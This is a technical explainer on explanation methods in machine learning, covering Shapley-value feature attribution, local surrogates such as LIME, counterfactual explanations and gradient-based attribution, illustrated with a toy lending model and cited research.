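# Mathematical definitions of explanation in machine learning: feature attribution, local surrogate models and counterfactual explanations compared

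## What the three kinds of explanation compute

An explanation method takes a trained model and returns a description of its behaviour that a person can read. People want such descriptions because the models are large. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. Even that small network has 941 weights, and reading them would not help a student who wants to know why the predicted grade is low.

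Three families of methods give short explanations of individual predictions. A *feature attribution* is a list of numbers, one per input feature, giving each feature's contribution to the prediction. A *local surrogate model* is a simple model that imitates the complex one only near the input being explained. A *counterfactual explanation* is an input close to the original that receives a different, specified output. In Wachter and colleagues' example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000.

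The oldest ingredient is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 (Hart, *Shapley Value*, 2008), and his paper, *A value for n-person games*, shows that it is the only rule that satisfies three axioms. The local surrogate became a general tool with LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built SHAP on the Shapley value, which a few earlier methods had already applied to models. In the same year, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, an attribution method based on slopes, and Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions.

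### A model, a score and a decision

A model is a function f that takes an input x = (x1, ..., xd), a list of d features, and returns a number f(x), the score. The lender makes a decision by applying a threshold to that score, approving everyone at or above it and declining everyone below it.

One small model will serve for every method. Let

f(x1, x2) = x1·x2²,

where x1 is an applicant's income and x2 the applicant's savings, both in arbitrary units and neither negative. The lender approves at a score of 4. The applicant has x = (2, 1), so the score is 2·1² = 2 and the lender declines. Where a method needs a reference input to compare the applicant with, the default is x′ = (0, 0), a person with no income and no savings, whose score is 0.

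No real lender would use this formula, but it is a useful example because its two features interact, so the effect of an extra unit of income on the score depends on how much the applicant has saved. In an additive score such as 3x1 + x2, each feature's share is naturally its coefficient times its distance from the reference value. When the features are multiplied, there is no such obvious way to divide the score between them. The square also makes the score curve as savings grow.

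A *local explanation* describes the model's output at one input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) write it as E(f, x), a function of the model f and the input x, in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* "Post-hoc" means that the method is applied after training and does not change the model. A *global* explanation describes f over all its inputs, and the two can differ sharply. Savings matter a great deal to the lender's model overall, but they do not matter for an applicant with no income, because f(0, x2) = 0 for every value of x2. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that are important globally may be unimportant locally, and vice versa.

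### Three questions about one applicant

Feature attribution measures how much each feature contributes to the score. The applicant scores 2 and the reference person scores 0. The attribution is a pair of numbers (φ1, φ2), which represent how much of that difference comes from income and how much from savings. Many methods require the pair to add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is 2 here. This property is called *completeness*.

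A local surrogate is a simple function g that behaves like f near x, for instance g(x1, x2) = w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2 with particular numbers for the weights. A reader can evaluate g at other inputs, which is impossible with a pair of contributions, but the result is trustworthy only for inputs close to the applicant's.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input for which the lender would make a different decision. Here, that is another applicant, real or imaginary, with a score of at least 4.

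Only the counterfactual depends on the threshold. If the lender lowered the threshold from 4 to 3, every attribution of the score and every surrogate for it would stay the same, but the nearest approved input would be closer. So even if a feature contributes a large share of the score, changing it may not be the way to get a different decision. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) state in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that changing the important features may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a different outcome, and that a counterfactual may leave the most important features unchanged.

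### What the user has to supply

None of these questions has an answer in f alone.

To find what income contributed, an attribution method compares the model's score with and without it. But f expects two numbers, and most models, as Lundberg and Lee note, cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, so someone has to decide what replaces the absent feature. Sundararajan and colleagues connect this comparison with the way people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They model absence with a single *baseline*, the reference input x′; for a network that recognises objects in photographs, they use a black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including the population mean and a random draw from the training data.

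The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. The applicant's income of 2 raises the score relative to a person with nothing but lowers it relative to an average customer with an income of 3.

The *value function* v(S) records such a decision in general form. It gives the model's output when only the features in the set S count as known. With two features, v has four values: v of the empty set, v({1}), v({2}) and v({1, 2}). The last is always f(x) = 2, since everything is known. The other three depend on how the user treats absent features. Shapley's axioms do not determine that treatment, because they single out one division only after someone has chosen v. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes how this leads to several different Shapley values for one prediction.

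Many value functions use an *expectation*, the average of f over inputs drawn from a distribution, with each input weighted by its probability. A *conditional expectation* averages only over inputs that share a stated value, such as all applicants with an income of 2. The average of a model's outputs can differ from its output at the average input. For example, if a number is 0 or 2 with equal probability, its square averages 2, while the square of its average is 1. So one value function might replace unknown savings with the mean, while another averages the score over possible levels of savings, and the two give different results for a curved model like the lender's.

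Building a surrogate requires a *neighbourhood*, the distribution of perturbed inputs on which g should imitate f, and a class of simple models from which to pick g. Ribeiro and colleagues allow linear formulas, decision trees or lists of rules, and add a penalty for complexity, because a linear formula with hundreds of terms is no easier to read than many models it might replace. The usual tool is *linear regression*, which picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the formula and the observed values. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. The fitted formula predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a pupil with the average grade in Portuguese, and 0.77 more for each additional point in Portuguese. LIME runs the same kind of regression,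 but uses the model's own outputs at invented inputs around x as the observed values and gives nearer inputs more weight.

Wachter and colleagues describe a trade-off between how good a local approximation is, how easy it is to understand and how large a region it holds in. A wider neighbourhood gives a formula that covers more applicants but fits each of them less well.

Shrinking the neighbourhood to a point gives the *gradient*, ∇f(x), which lists the slope of f at x for each feature with the others held fixed. For 3x1 + x2, the gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, the same as the coefficients, and Sundararajan and colleagues call gradients the natural analogue of coefficients for a deep network. For a curved function, the slopes change from one input to the next. A gradient needs no baseline or neighbourhood width, but using a gradient is still a choice to measure the effect of very small changes,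 and a declined applicant may well need a large change.

A counterfactual needs a *distance*, to define "close", and a set of allowed changes. The lender's formula doesn't determine whether one more unit of savings is as big a step as one more unit of income. In Wachter and colleagues' experiment with the law students, the choice of distance changed the result. One student had a college grade average of 2.4, an entrance-test score of 28.5 and a predicted law-school grade well below the mean. The researchers searched for the closest input whose predicted grade equalled the mean. With plain squared distance, the search doubled the grade average to 4.8 and raised the test score only to 29.4. With the sum of absolute changes, each scaled by how much the feature varies among students, the grade average stayed at 2.4 and the test score rose to 35.8.

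Both searches also changed the student's recorded race from black to white. This is valuable evidence about the model because it shows that the output depends on race. The student cannot act on it, however, so a method meant to give advice would have to forbid the change. The set of allowed changes therefore depends on the explanation's purpose.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and ask authors to report them along with the numbers. The same request makes sense for surrogates and counterfactuals. If a paper reports an attribution without its baseline, or a counterfactual without its distance measure, readers have to guess what was computed.

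### The model, the world and advice

Every method described so far works by evaluating f, so it primarily describes f. Readers often read more into the result, taking it as a finding about the world that produced the data or as a recommendation to the person concerned.

An explanation can describe a model accurately without describing the world. A text classifier in Ribeiro and colleagues' paper sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation revealed that the classifier's high accuracy depended on an accident of the dataset, but it is not evidence that atheists generally use the word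 "Posting" more often.

Freiesleben and colleagues call the two aims *model audit* and *scientific inference*, and insist that researchers not conflate them. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against an outside standard, legal or factual. A scientist who has come to trust the model wants to use it to learn about the phenomenon. The auditor may care how the model treats a combination of features that never occurs in reality, but the scientist does not.

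The aim also affects which mathematical definition to pick. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on US health-survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They computed Shapley values with two value functions. The one that breaks the statistical links between known and unknown features gave body mass index no credit, while the one that keeps those links gave it some, because it correlates with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues defend both results. Someone refused a loan wants to know how the bank's particular model works, so credit for an unused feature would mislead them. A biologist looking for genes that influence a drug's effect cares little which of several correlated genes one model picked, and is better off with credit spread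 among them.

Even the reading that stays close to the data yields only associations. The slope of 0.77 in the school example is no reason to expect that tutoring in Portuguese would raise a pupil's mathematics grade, because good pupils may do well in both subjects. Freiesleben and colleagues restrict their framework to questions of association for ordinary supervised models. Causal conclusions need further assumptions about how the data arose.

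*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) distinguishes two questions a refused borrower may ask: why the bank rejected the application, and how to get the loan in future. *Recourse* is an action that leads to a better decision. Wachter and colleagues meant counterfactuals to answer both questions and to give grounds for contesting a decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual identifies the feature values a person needs to reach, but not the actions that would produce them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) repeats the objection and argues that treating a counterfactual as a course of action assumes that features are independent, so that a person can change one and leave the rest in place. Features are rarely independent. An applicant who takes a second job raises income now and probably savings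 some months later, and so ends up with an input that the counterfactual search did not cover.

Wachter and colleagues conceded from the start that their method assumes features change independently. They defended this assumption partly by arguing that people also use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and a typing error in one field does not alter the others. They added that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience. The first argument supports using counterfactuals to check and contest a decision, but gives much weaker support for using them to act on one, because changing one feature in practice also changes others.

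An applicant can also get approved without deserving approval. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) calls a changed prediction *acceptance* and a change in the underlying state *improvement*, and argues that recourse should bring about both. For example, an applicant who borrows from a relative for a week to raise their savings balance may pass the lender's threshold without being any more able to repay the loan, even though f works exactly as written.

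## Feature attribution with Shapley values

A cooperative game has a set of players N = {1, ..., d} and a function v. For every group S of players, or *coalition*, v(S) is the payoff the group can earn on its own, and the empty group ∅ earns 0. The problem is to divide v(N), the payoff of the full group, among the players. When player i joins S, the payoff changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the player's *marginal contribution* to S. The same player may add a great deal to one coalition and nothing to another.

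Shapley's rule averages over these cases. Let the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all d! orders equally likely, and give each player the average of what they add on arrival. In |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! of those orders, exactly the members of S arrive before player i. So the *Shapley value* of player i is

φi = Σ [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

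Shapley values explain a prediction by treating the features as players and the value function v as the payoff, so that v(N) = f(x). The model's output with no feature known, v(∅), is usually not 0, but subtracting this constant from v leaves every marginal contribution unchanged. The attributions therefore add up to f(x) − v(∅), a property called completeness.

The lender's model, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2², has two features and so only two orders. Take the applicant (2, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). If income arrives first, the input changes from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and the score stays at 0; savings then raise it to 2. If savings arrive first, they add nothing and income adds 2. Each feature adds 0 in one order and 2 in the other, so each gets 1. Other baselines give other answers:

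| Baseline | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Attribution (φ1, φ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | (0, 2) |

All three reference people score 0, so the difference to divide between income and savings is 2 each time. The person at (0, 1) has the same savings as the applicant but no income, so income accounts for the whole difference. Savings account for all of it when the reference is the person at (2, 0), who has the same income as the applicant but no savings.

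### Four axioms and one solution

Game theorists usually state four axioms for a fair division:

- *Efficiency*: the players' values add up to v(N).
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
- *Null player*: a player who never adds anything gets 0.
- *Additivity*: a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's values in each.

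(Shapley's own paper counts three, because one of its axioms covers both efficiency and null players.)

The proof that only one rule satisfies the Shapley axioms starts with simple games in which any group containing all of a coalition T gets a payoff c, and any other group gets 0. The axioms fully determine how the payoff is divided in these games. Players outside T add nothing, so they get 0. Players inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is c/|T|.

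Every game is a sum of these simple games, one for each coalition T, and there is only one choice of amounts c(T) that works:

c(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) · v(L), summed over all subsets L of T.

For a pair, c({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). Game theorists call c(T) the *dividend* of T, the amount its members produce together beyond what the smaller groups within T produce. By additivity, player i's value must be the sum of c(T)/|T| over all coalitions T that include i. Averaging over arrival orders satisfies all four axioms, so it is the same rule.

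With the baseline (0, 0), each feature alone has a dividend of 0 and the pair has a dividend of 2, which the formula splits equally between the two features. With the baseline (0, 1), income alone has a dividend of 2 and the pair has a dividend of 0.

### Three value functions

Each row of the table above is the unique Shapley value of its own game. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason to prefer any of the versions in use, of which three are common.

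The *single-baseline* version takes the values of the absent features from the baseline, so v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest), where x_S is the applicant's values for the features in S.

The *interventional* version, also called marginal, draws the absent features from the data without regard to the known ones and averages the model's output: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. Averaging single-baseline attributions over many baselines drawn from the data gives the same result. If half of the lender's customers are at (0, 1) and half at (2, 0), the applicant's attribution is the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2), which is (1, 1).

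The *conditional* version, also called observational, averages only over inputs that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The interventional and conditional versions agree when the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example to show how far they can differ otherwise. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, a model that ignores its second input. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let them always be equal. For the input (1, 1):

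| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Attribution (φ1, φ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |

Only v({2}) differs. The conditional expectation rises to 1 because x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, whereas setting x2 to 1 and drawing x1 from the data leaves the average at 0.5.

The conditional version gives half the credit to x2, a feature the model never uses. This is consistent with the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to players in the game v, and x2 is not a null player in v. The axioms guarantee something about f only to the extent that v preserves the properties of f.

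The name SHAP can refer to either the conditional or the interventional version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, gives interventional estimates because it draws absent features from the data as if they were independent of the known ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) tabulates this mismatch and lists TreeSHAP, the algorithm for decision trees, in both forms.

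### Which version is right

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real features from the model's inputs, which cause its output. Changing the income input does not change the savings input, even if income and savings are correlated in the world. So the inputs that have not been set should keep their unconditional joint distribution, as they do in the interventional expectation. The argument does not require knowing how income affects savings. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was better than their definition, and estimating the conditional expectation more accurately makes SHAP worse.

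The usual objection to the interventional version is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. To compute v({2}) in the binary example, it evaluates the model at (0, 1), which never occurs. A real model has no training data there, so its output may be arbitrary.

Sundararajan and Najmi found that the conditional version also has a practical problem when an analyst estimates the expectation from the training data by averaging over the rows that match the known values. If nobody else has the applicant's income of 2,317.40, only one row matches once income is known. When all the applicant's values are unique, v(S) = f(x) for every non-empty S, and all features get equal credit regardless of the model. They tested this on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features and a linear model that used only three of them. The conditional version gave credit to the seven unused features,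 and all ten attributions became identical after the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data. Treating nearby values as matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close values must be to count as a match.

They propose the single-baseline version and prove that it is the only efficient method that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null-player condition, two further axioms and some minor technical conditions. One of the further axioms is that changing a feature's units or zero point must not change its attribution. The other is that if f never falls as a feature grows, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. These conditions are stated for the model f rather than for v, but somebody still has to pick the baseline.

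Another objection is that taking expectations can break symmetry. For f = x1 + x2 and the input (2, 2), the two features get different attributions if their averages differ. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, since a value further from its average explains more of why the output is unusual. This seems right, because the attributions are measured relative to a baseline, and the baseline is different for each feature.

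Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment supporting each version. In the loan experiment, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. However, the test favours this ranking because, in a linear model with coefficients β and feature averages μ, the interventional attribution βi·(xi − μi) is exactly how much the score falls when feature i is set to its average.

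For biology, Chen and colleagues used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones. They also found that the Elastic Net, another linear model, spreads weight over correlated genes, so its interventional attributions reflect the correlations too. A researcher who wants credit spread among related features can therefore change the model instead of the explanation method.

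*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version, which counts a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features. In the binary example, suppose x2 causes x1. Setting x2 to 1 then makes x1 equal 1, and the attribution is (0.25, 0.25). If x1 causes x2 instead, setting x2 does not change x1, and the attribution is (0.5, 0). Unlike the interventional version, this method requires knowledge of the causal relationships between features.

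The interventional version is arguably better for finding out what a given model computes. The conditional version measures how much one can learn about the output from a feature's value.

### Objections to the game itself

Kumar and colleagues doubt that either version measures importance. They object to the conditional version because its result depends on which features count as players. Let A and B be independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model output A·B. When both features are 1, the output is 1. The average output is 0.25, so the two features share the difference of 0.75 equally and each gets 0.375. Adding a feature C that is an exact copy of B leaves the model's predictions unchanged for every input that can occur, but A's share rises to about 0.417, and B and C get about 0.167 each, which together is less than B had before.

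The same effect explains Sundararajan and Najmi's finding that the conditional attributions for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of the attributions for each model. In their example, a feature y gets 22.5 for the model y² and 13.25 for y² + x, but the 22.5 comes from a game in which y is the only player. When x and y are both players in every game, y gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for the model x, which add up to 13.25.

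One reply is to use the interventional version, which gives 0 to a copy of a feature that the model doesn't use and leaves the other features' shares unchanged. Another, which Kumar and colleagues credit to Frye and colleagues, drops symmetry and averages only over orders that add causes before their effects, so a redundant effect gets 0. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend heavily on what the analyst knows about the causes.

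They object that the interventional version evaluates the model on impossible inputs. If a dataset contains an engineered feature x3 = x1·x2, drawing x3 separately nearly always breaks the equation. Slack and colleagues, whom they cite, exploited this with a model that discriminated on real inputs but not on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair. Janzing and colleagues' argument partly answers the objection, since the response to an odd input is a property of the model. But an auditor cares about how the model treats real applicants.

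Critics also question the additivity axiom. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms, since adding two games together has no obvious meaning. Without it, the other axioms would also allow a rule that gives null players nothing and everyone else equal shares. They show that Shapley values do exactly this for some models. When the model is a product of d independent features that each average 0, every feature gets f(x)/d, however large or small its own value. The lender's model behaves the same way with the baseline (0, 0). An applicant at (200, 0.1) also scores 2, and the attribution is again (1, 1). But additivity also makes the attributions of a sum of trees equal to the sum of the trees' attributions, and it gives linear models sensible attributions. For products, the equal split is less of a problem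 than reporting it without the interaction behind it, and interaction indices can fix that.

The last objection is that people cannot tell from Shapley values what they should do. Kumar and colleagues take f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x normally distributed around 0 with variance 1. A person at x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so x gets an attribution of +2. Increasing x would nevertheless lower the score, because 2 is the maximum. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that agrees with the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, so that only changeable features get credit. This improves the comparison, but the attribution is still not advice, because a Shapley value averages the effects of many different changes and the applicant will make only one.

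### What SHAP recovers exactly

For one class of models the interpretation is simple. A *generalised additive model* is a constant plus a separate function of each feature, f(x) = f0 + f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd). The functions may curve or jump, but features do not interact. In the interventional game, each absent feature contributes its average, E[fi(Xi)], and each known one contributes fi(xi). So when feature i joins a coalition, the payoff changes by the same amount whoever is already there, and

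φi = fi(xi) − E[fi(Xi)].

For a generalized additive model, SHAP returns each component of the model, centred so that its average is 0. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that this holds however the features depend on one another. They also trained such a model on US census data and ran KernelSHAP with its default settings. The attributions fell almost exactly on the curve of the component they checked.

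Although SHAP is a local explanation, it does not describe the model's behaviour near x. With a single baseline x′ and two features, the attribution depends on f at only four inputs, the corners of the rectangle with x′ and x at opposite corners. Changing f everywhere else, including right next to x, would leave the attribution the same. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that Shapley values are unrelated to the gradient and do not approximate the function locally.

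The recovery result holds for conditional SHAP only if the features are independent. In the binary example, the model f = x1 is additive, yet its conditional dividends at (1, 1) are 0.5 for x1, 0.5 for x2 and −0.5 for the pair. The negative term corrects for counting the same information twice. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, call this interaction *redundancy*, as opposed to *synergy*, where features contribute more together than separately. They prove that conditional SHAP is a sufficient basis for testing hypotheses about a class of models if and only if the class has no interactions of either kind. When features are correlated, this condition excludes even some additive models.

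Enouen and Liu turn this into a practical check by training an additive model on the same data as the complex model. If the additive model matches the complex model's accuracy or can reproduce its predictions, the complex model's SHAP values are generally trustworthy. Additive models match complex ones on many tabular datasets, but they fell far short on a bird-classification task with photographs. Reproducing the predictions is more convincing than matching the accuracy, because two equally accurate models can work differently.

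### How interactions disappear into the shares

Outside additive models, the dividend formula gives each feature's Shapley value as its own component, plus half of every pairwise interaction it belongs to, plus a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a single attribution therefore does not show whether a feature acted alone or only in combination. A feature can have a Shapley value of 0 while taking part in several interactions whose contributions cancel. Different models can also share the same Shapley values. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but become informative when the trees are shallow. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for true-or-false functions, features irrelevant to every minimal rule behind a prediction can rank above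 relevant ones.

An interaction index reports the joint effects separately. For features i and j, the pairwise Shapley interaction index averages

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over the coalitions S that contain neither. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, read a positive index as a sign that the two features complement each other and a negative one as a sign of redundancy. With only two features, S must be empty and the index is the pair's dividend. For the lender it is 2 with the baseline (0, 0) and 0 with (0, 1) or (2, 0). Interaction is therefore relative to the baseline as well, since someone who already shares the applicant's savings needs only the income.

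Bordt and von Luxburg generalise this to *n-Shapley values*, which assign a number to every group of at most n features. With n = 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2 and the baseline (0, 0), the lender's explanation becomes 0 for income, 0 for savings and 2 for the pair, which describes a product much better than (1, 1). Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, with an interventional value function, n-Shapley values recover any model whose interactions involve at most n features, as do the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices.

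Including groups of features makes an explanation longer, since ten features have 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty groups. Some models need the large groups. In Bordt and von Luxburg's tests, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking at the most similar cases in the training data, had a very high degree of interaction. It also tended to be less accurate than the additive model, and is easy to explain instead by showing the similar cases.

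### The cost of computing them

The exact formula requires computing v for all 2^d coalitions, which means 1,024 values for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. In the interventional version, each value is an average over the data.

For some models, there is probably no shortcut for computing SHAP values. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that when features are independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction is simple, since subtracting the sum of the SHAP values from f(x) gives the average. The paper also proves that computing SHAP values is #P-hard when the distribution is the training data itself. This makes it at least as hard as counting how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

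*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows in more detail which cases are tractable. Single-baseline and interventional values take polynomial time to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees that predict a number, even when the inputs follow a hidden Markov model, a standard model of dependent sequences. For several kinds of neural network, and for tree ensembles that output a class, even these versions are intractable. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) extends the tractability results to a more expressive class of models and studies how much parallel computing can help. *Verified SHAP* (2026) works with provable bounds on the exact values for neural networks.

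Shapley values are easy to compute for trees because each leaf is a small game that can be solved by hand. Take one applicant, one baseline and one leaf with output ℓ. Suppose *a* of the features tested on the way to the leaf pass only with the applicant's value, *b* pass only with the baseline's value, and the rest pass with both. A mixed input reaches the leaf only if it takes all *a* features from the applicant and all *b* from the baseline. A feature of the first kind changes the output only when it switches to the applicant's value after the other *a* − 1 and before all *b*, so its share is ℓ·(*a* − 1)!·*b*!/(*a* + *b*)!. Similarly, a feature of the second kind gets −ℓ·*a*!·(*b* − 1)!/(*a* + *b*)!. Adding these shares over leaves, baselines and trees gives the exact answer without listing any coalitions. This works for a sum of trees because Shapley values are additive, but not for a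 majority vote, which is not a sum of the trees' outputs.

For other models, analysts estimate Shapley values by sampling. The simplest method averages marginal contributions over random arrival orders, while KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression to a sample of coalitions. Estimates from small samples can be far off. *SalaMAnder* (2025) attributes a language model's answers to the mathematical expressions in its prompt. In one case it reports, with eight players, the relative error was 62% with five samples for each coalition size, 45% with 15 and 12% with 25. The error reached 0 at 35 samples because no size has more than 35 coalitions, so every coalition had been sampled. Pelegrina and colleagues reduce the number of evaluations by assuming that features do not interact in large groups. If only single features and pairs matter, ten features need 55 parameters instead of 1,024.

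Analysts must also estimate v from data, which introduces a second source of error. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction among k features. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but even a million samples were not enough to do the same for a seven-way interaction, although it was detectable. With too few samples, false effects appeared among smaller groups of features. Correlation between features also makes conditional values harder to estimate. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of a three-feature linear model, estimates were exact immediately when the features were independent and converged more slowly as the correlation grew.

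### When a small average justifies dropping a feature

Researchers in many sciences average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a dataset and discard features with a small average. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed that this practice, as usually carried out, is unsound for interventional SHAP. They constructed a model on data that lie on a ring in the plane. The first feature's SHAP value is exactly 0 at every point of the ring, yet the model's output clearly depends on that feature. Computing SHAP values requires the model's output at impossible inputs off the ring, and they chose those outputs so that the effects cancel.

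The remedy is to look at the SHAP values off the ring too. Define the *extended distribution* as the one in which every feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value is 0 at all points this distribution can produce if and only if the model does not depend on the feature there. They write the SHAP value of feature i as A − B, where A averages the value functions that include i and B averages those that leave it out. B cannot depend on feature i. If the SHAP value is 0 everywhere, then A = B, so A does not depend on feature i either. The hard part is showing that the step from f to A is reversible and that reversing it does not reintroduce a dependence on feature i, so f cannot depend on i.

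In practice, a feature's average absolute SHAP value is small rather than 0, but the error from ignoring the feature can still be bounded. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, and the average absolute SHAP value of feature i, computed entirely on the extended distribution, is at most ε. Then some function that ignores feature i matches the model with a mean squared error below d²·ε.

Because the bound contains the factor d², the average SHAP value must be very small to guarantee a low error. With ten features, guaranteeing a mean squared error of at most 0.01 requires an average SHAP value of at most 0.0001. If the average is 0.0025, the bound is 0.25, which is useless because always predicting 0.5 does as well for any model with outputs between 0 and 1. The error is also averaged over the extended distribution, so when features are strongly correlated, it mostly concerns inputs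 that never occur.

In practice, an analyst only has to shuffle each column of the data table independently, which removes the dependence between features, and then average the SHAP values computed on the shuffled table. The theorem extends to KernelSHAP, with an extra term for the finite sample, and holds whether or not KernelSHAP's estimates are close to the true Shapley values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues intend the result for the many researchers who already use SHAP to select features. They do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for this, because better methods exist.

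## Feature attribution with gradients and paths

Exact Shapley values require a lot of computation. In a neural network, however, a single backward pass gives the slope of the score with respect to every feature, and several attribution methods use only these slopes.

### Slopes at the input

The gradient describes how a very small change in each feature would affect the score. For the lender's model, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2², the slope is x2² for income and 2·x1·x2 for savings, so at the applicant (2, 1) the gradient is (1, 4). Adding 0.01 to savings raises the score by about 0.04. Adding a whole unit raises it by 6, from 2 to 8, because the slope grows with savings.

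A feature can matter a great deal to a score even where the score's gradient with respect to it is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. This problem is called *saturation*. The lender's decision is an extreme case. Approval jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is 0 for almost every applicant. Decision trees are also flat between their thresholds. Gradient methods therefore suit smooth scores but not decisions or trees.

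*Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the feature's value, giving xi·∂f/∂xi. In a linear score such as 3x1 + x2, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the score. For the applicant, the products are 2 and 4, which sum to 6, although the score is 2. The sum is three times the score because x1·x2·x2 has three multiplied terms, each of which contributes the full score to the sum.

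Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying the gradient by the input also causes problems in images. If black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. A sharp edge in the image can also produce an edge in the map even when the gradient has none.

Their own concern was noise. They moved an image along a segment so short that its two ends look the same to a person, and the network classified every image on the way correctly. The slopes for a single pixel nevertheless fluctuated sharply. *SmoothGrad* therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

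SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εk),

where each εk is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well for their classifier, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference. With σ = 0.5 and many copies, the applicant's result approaches (1.25, 4).

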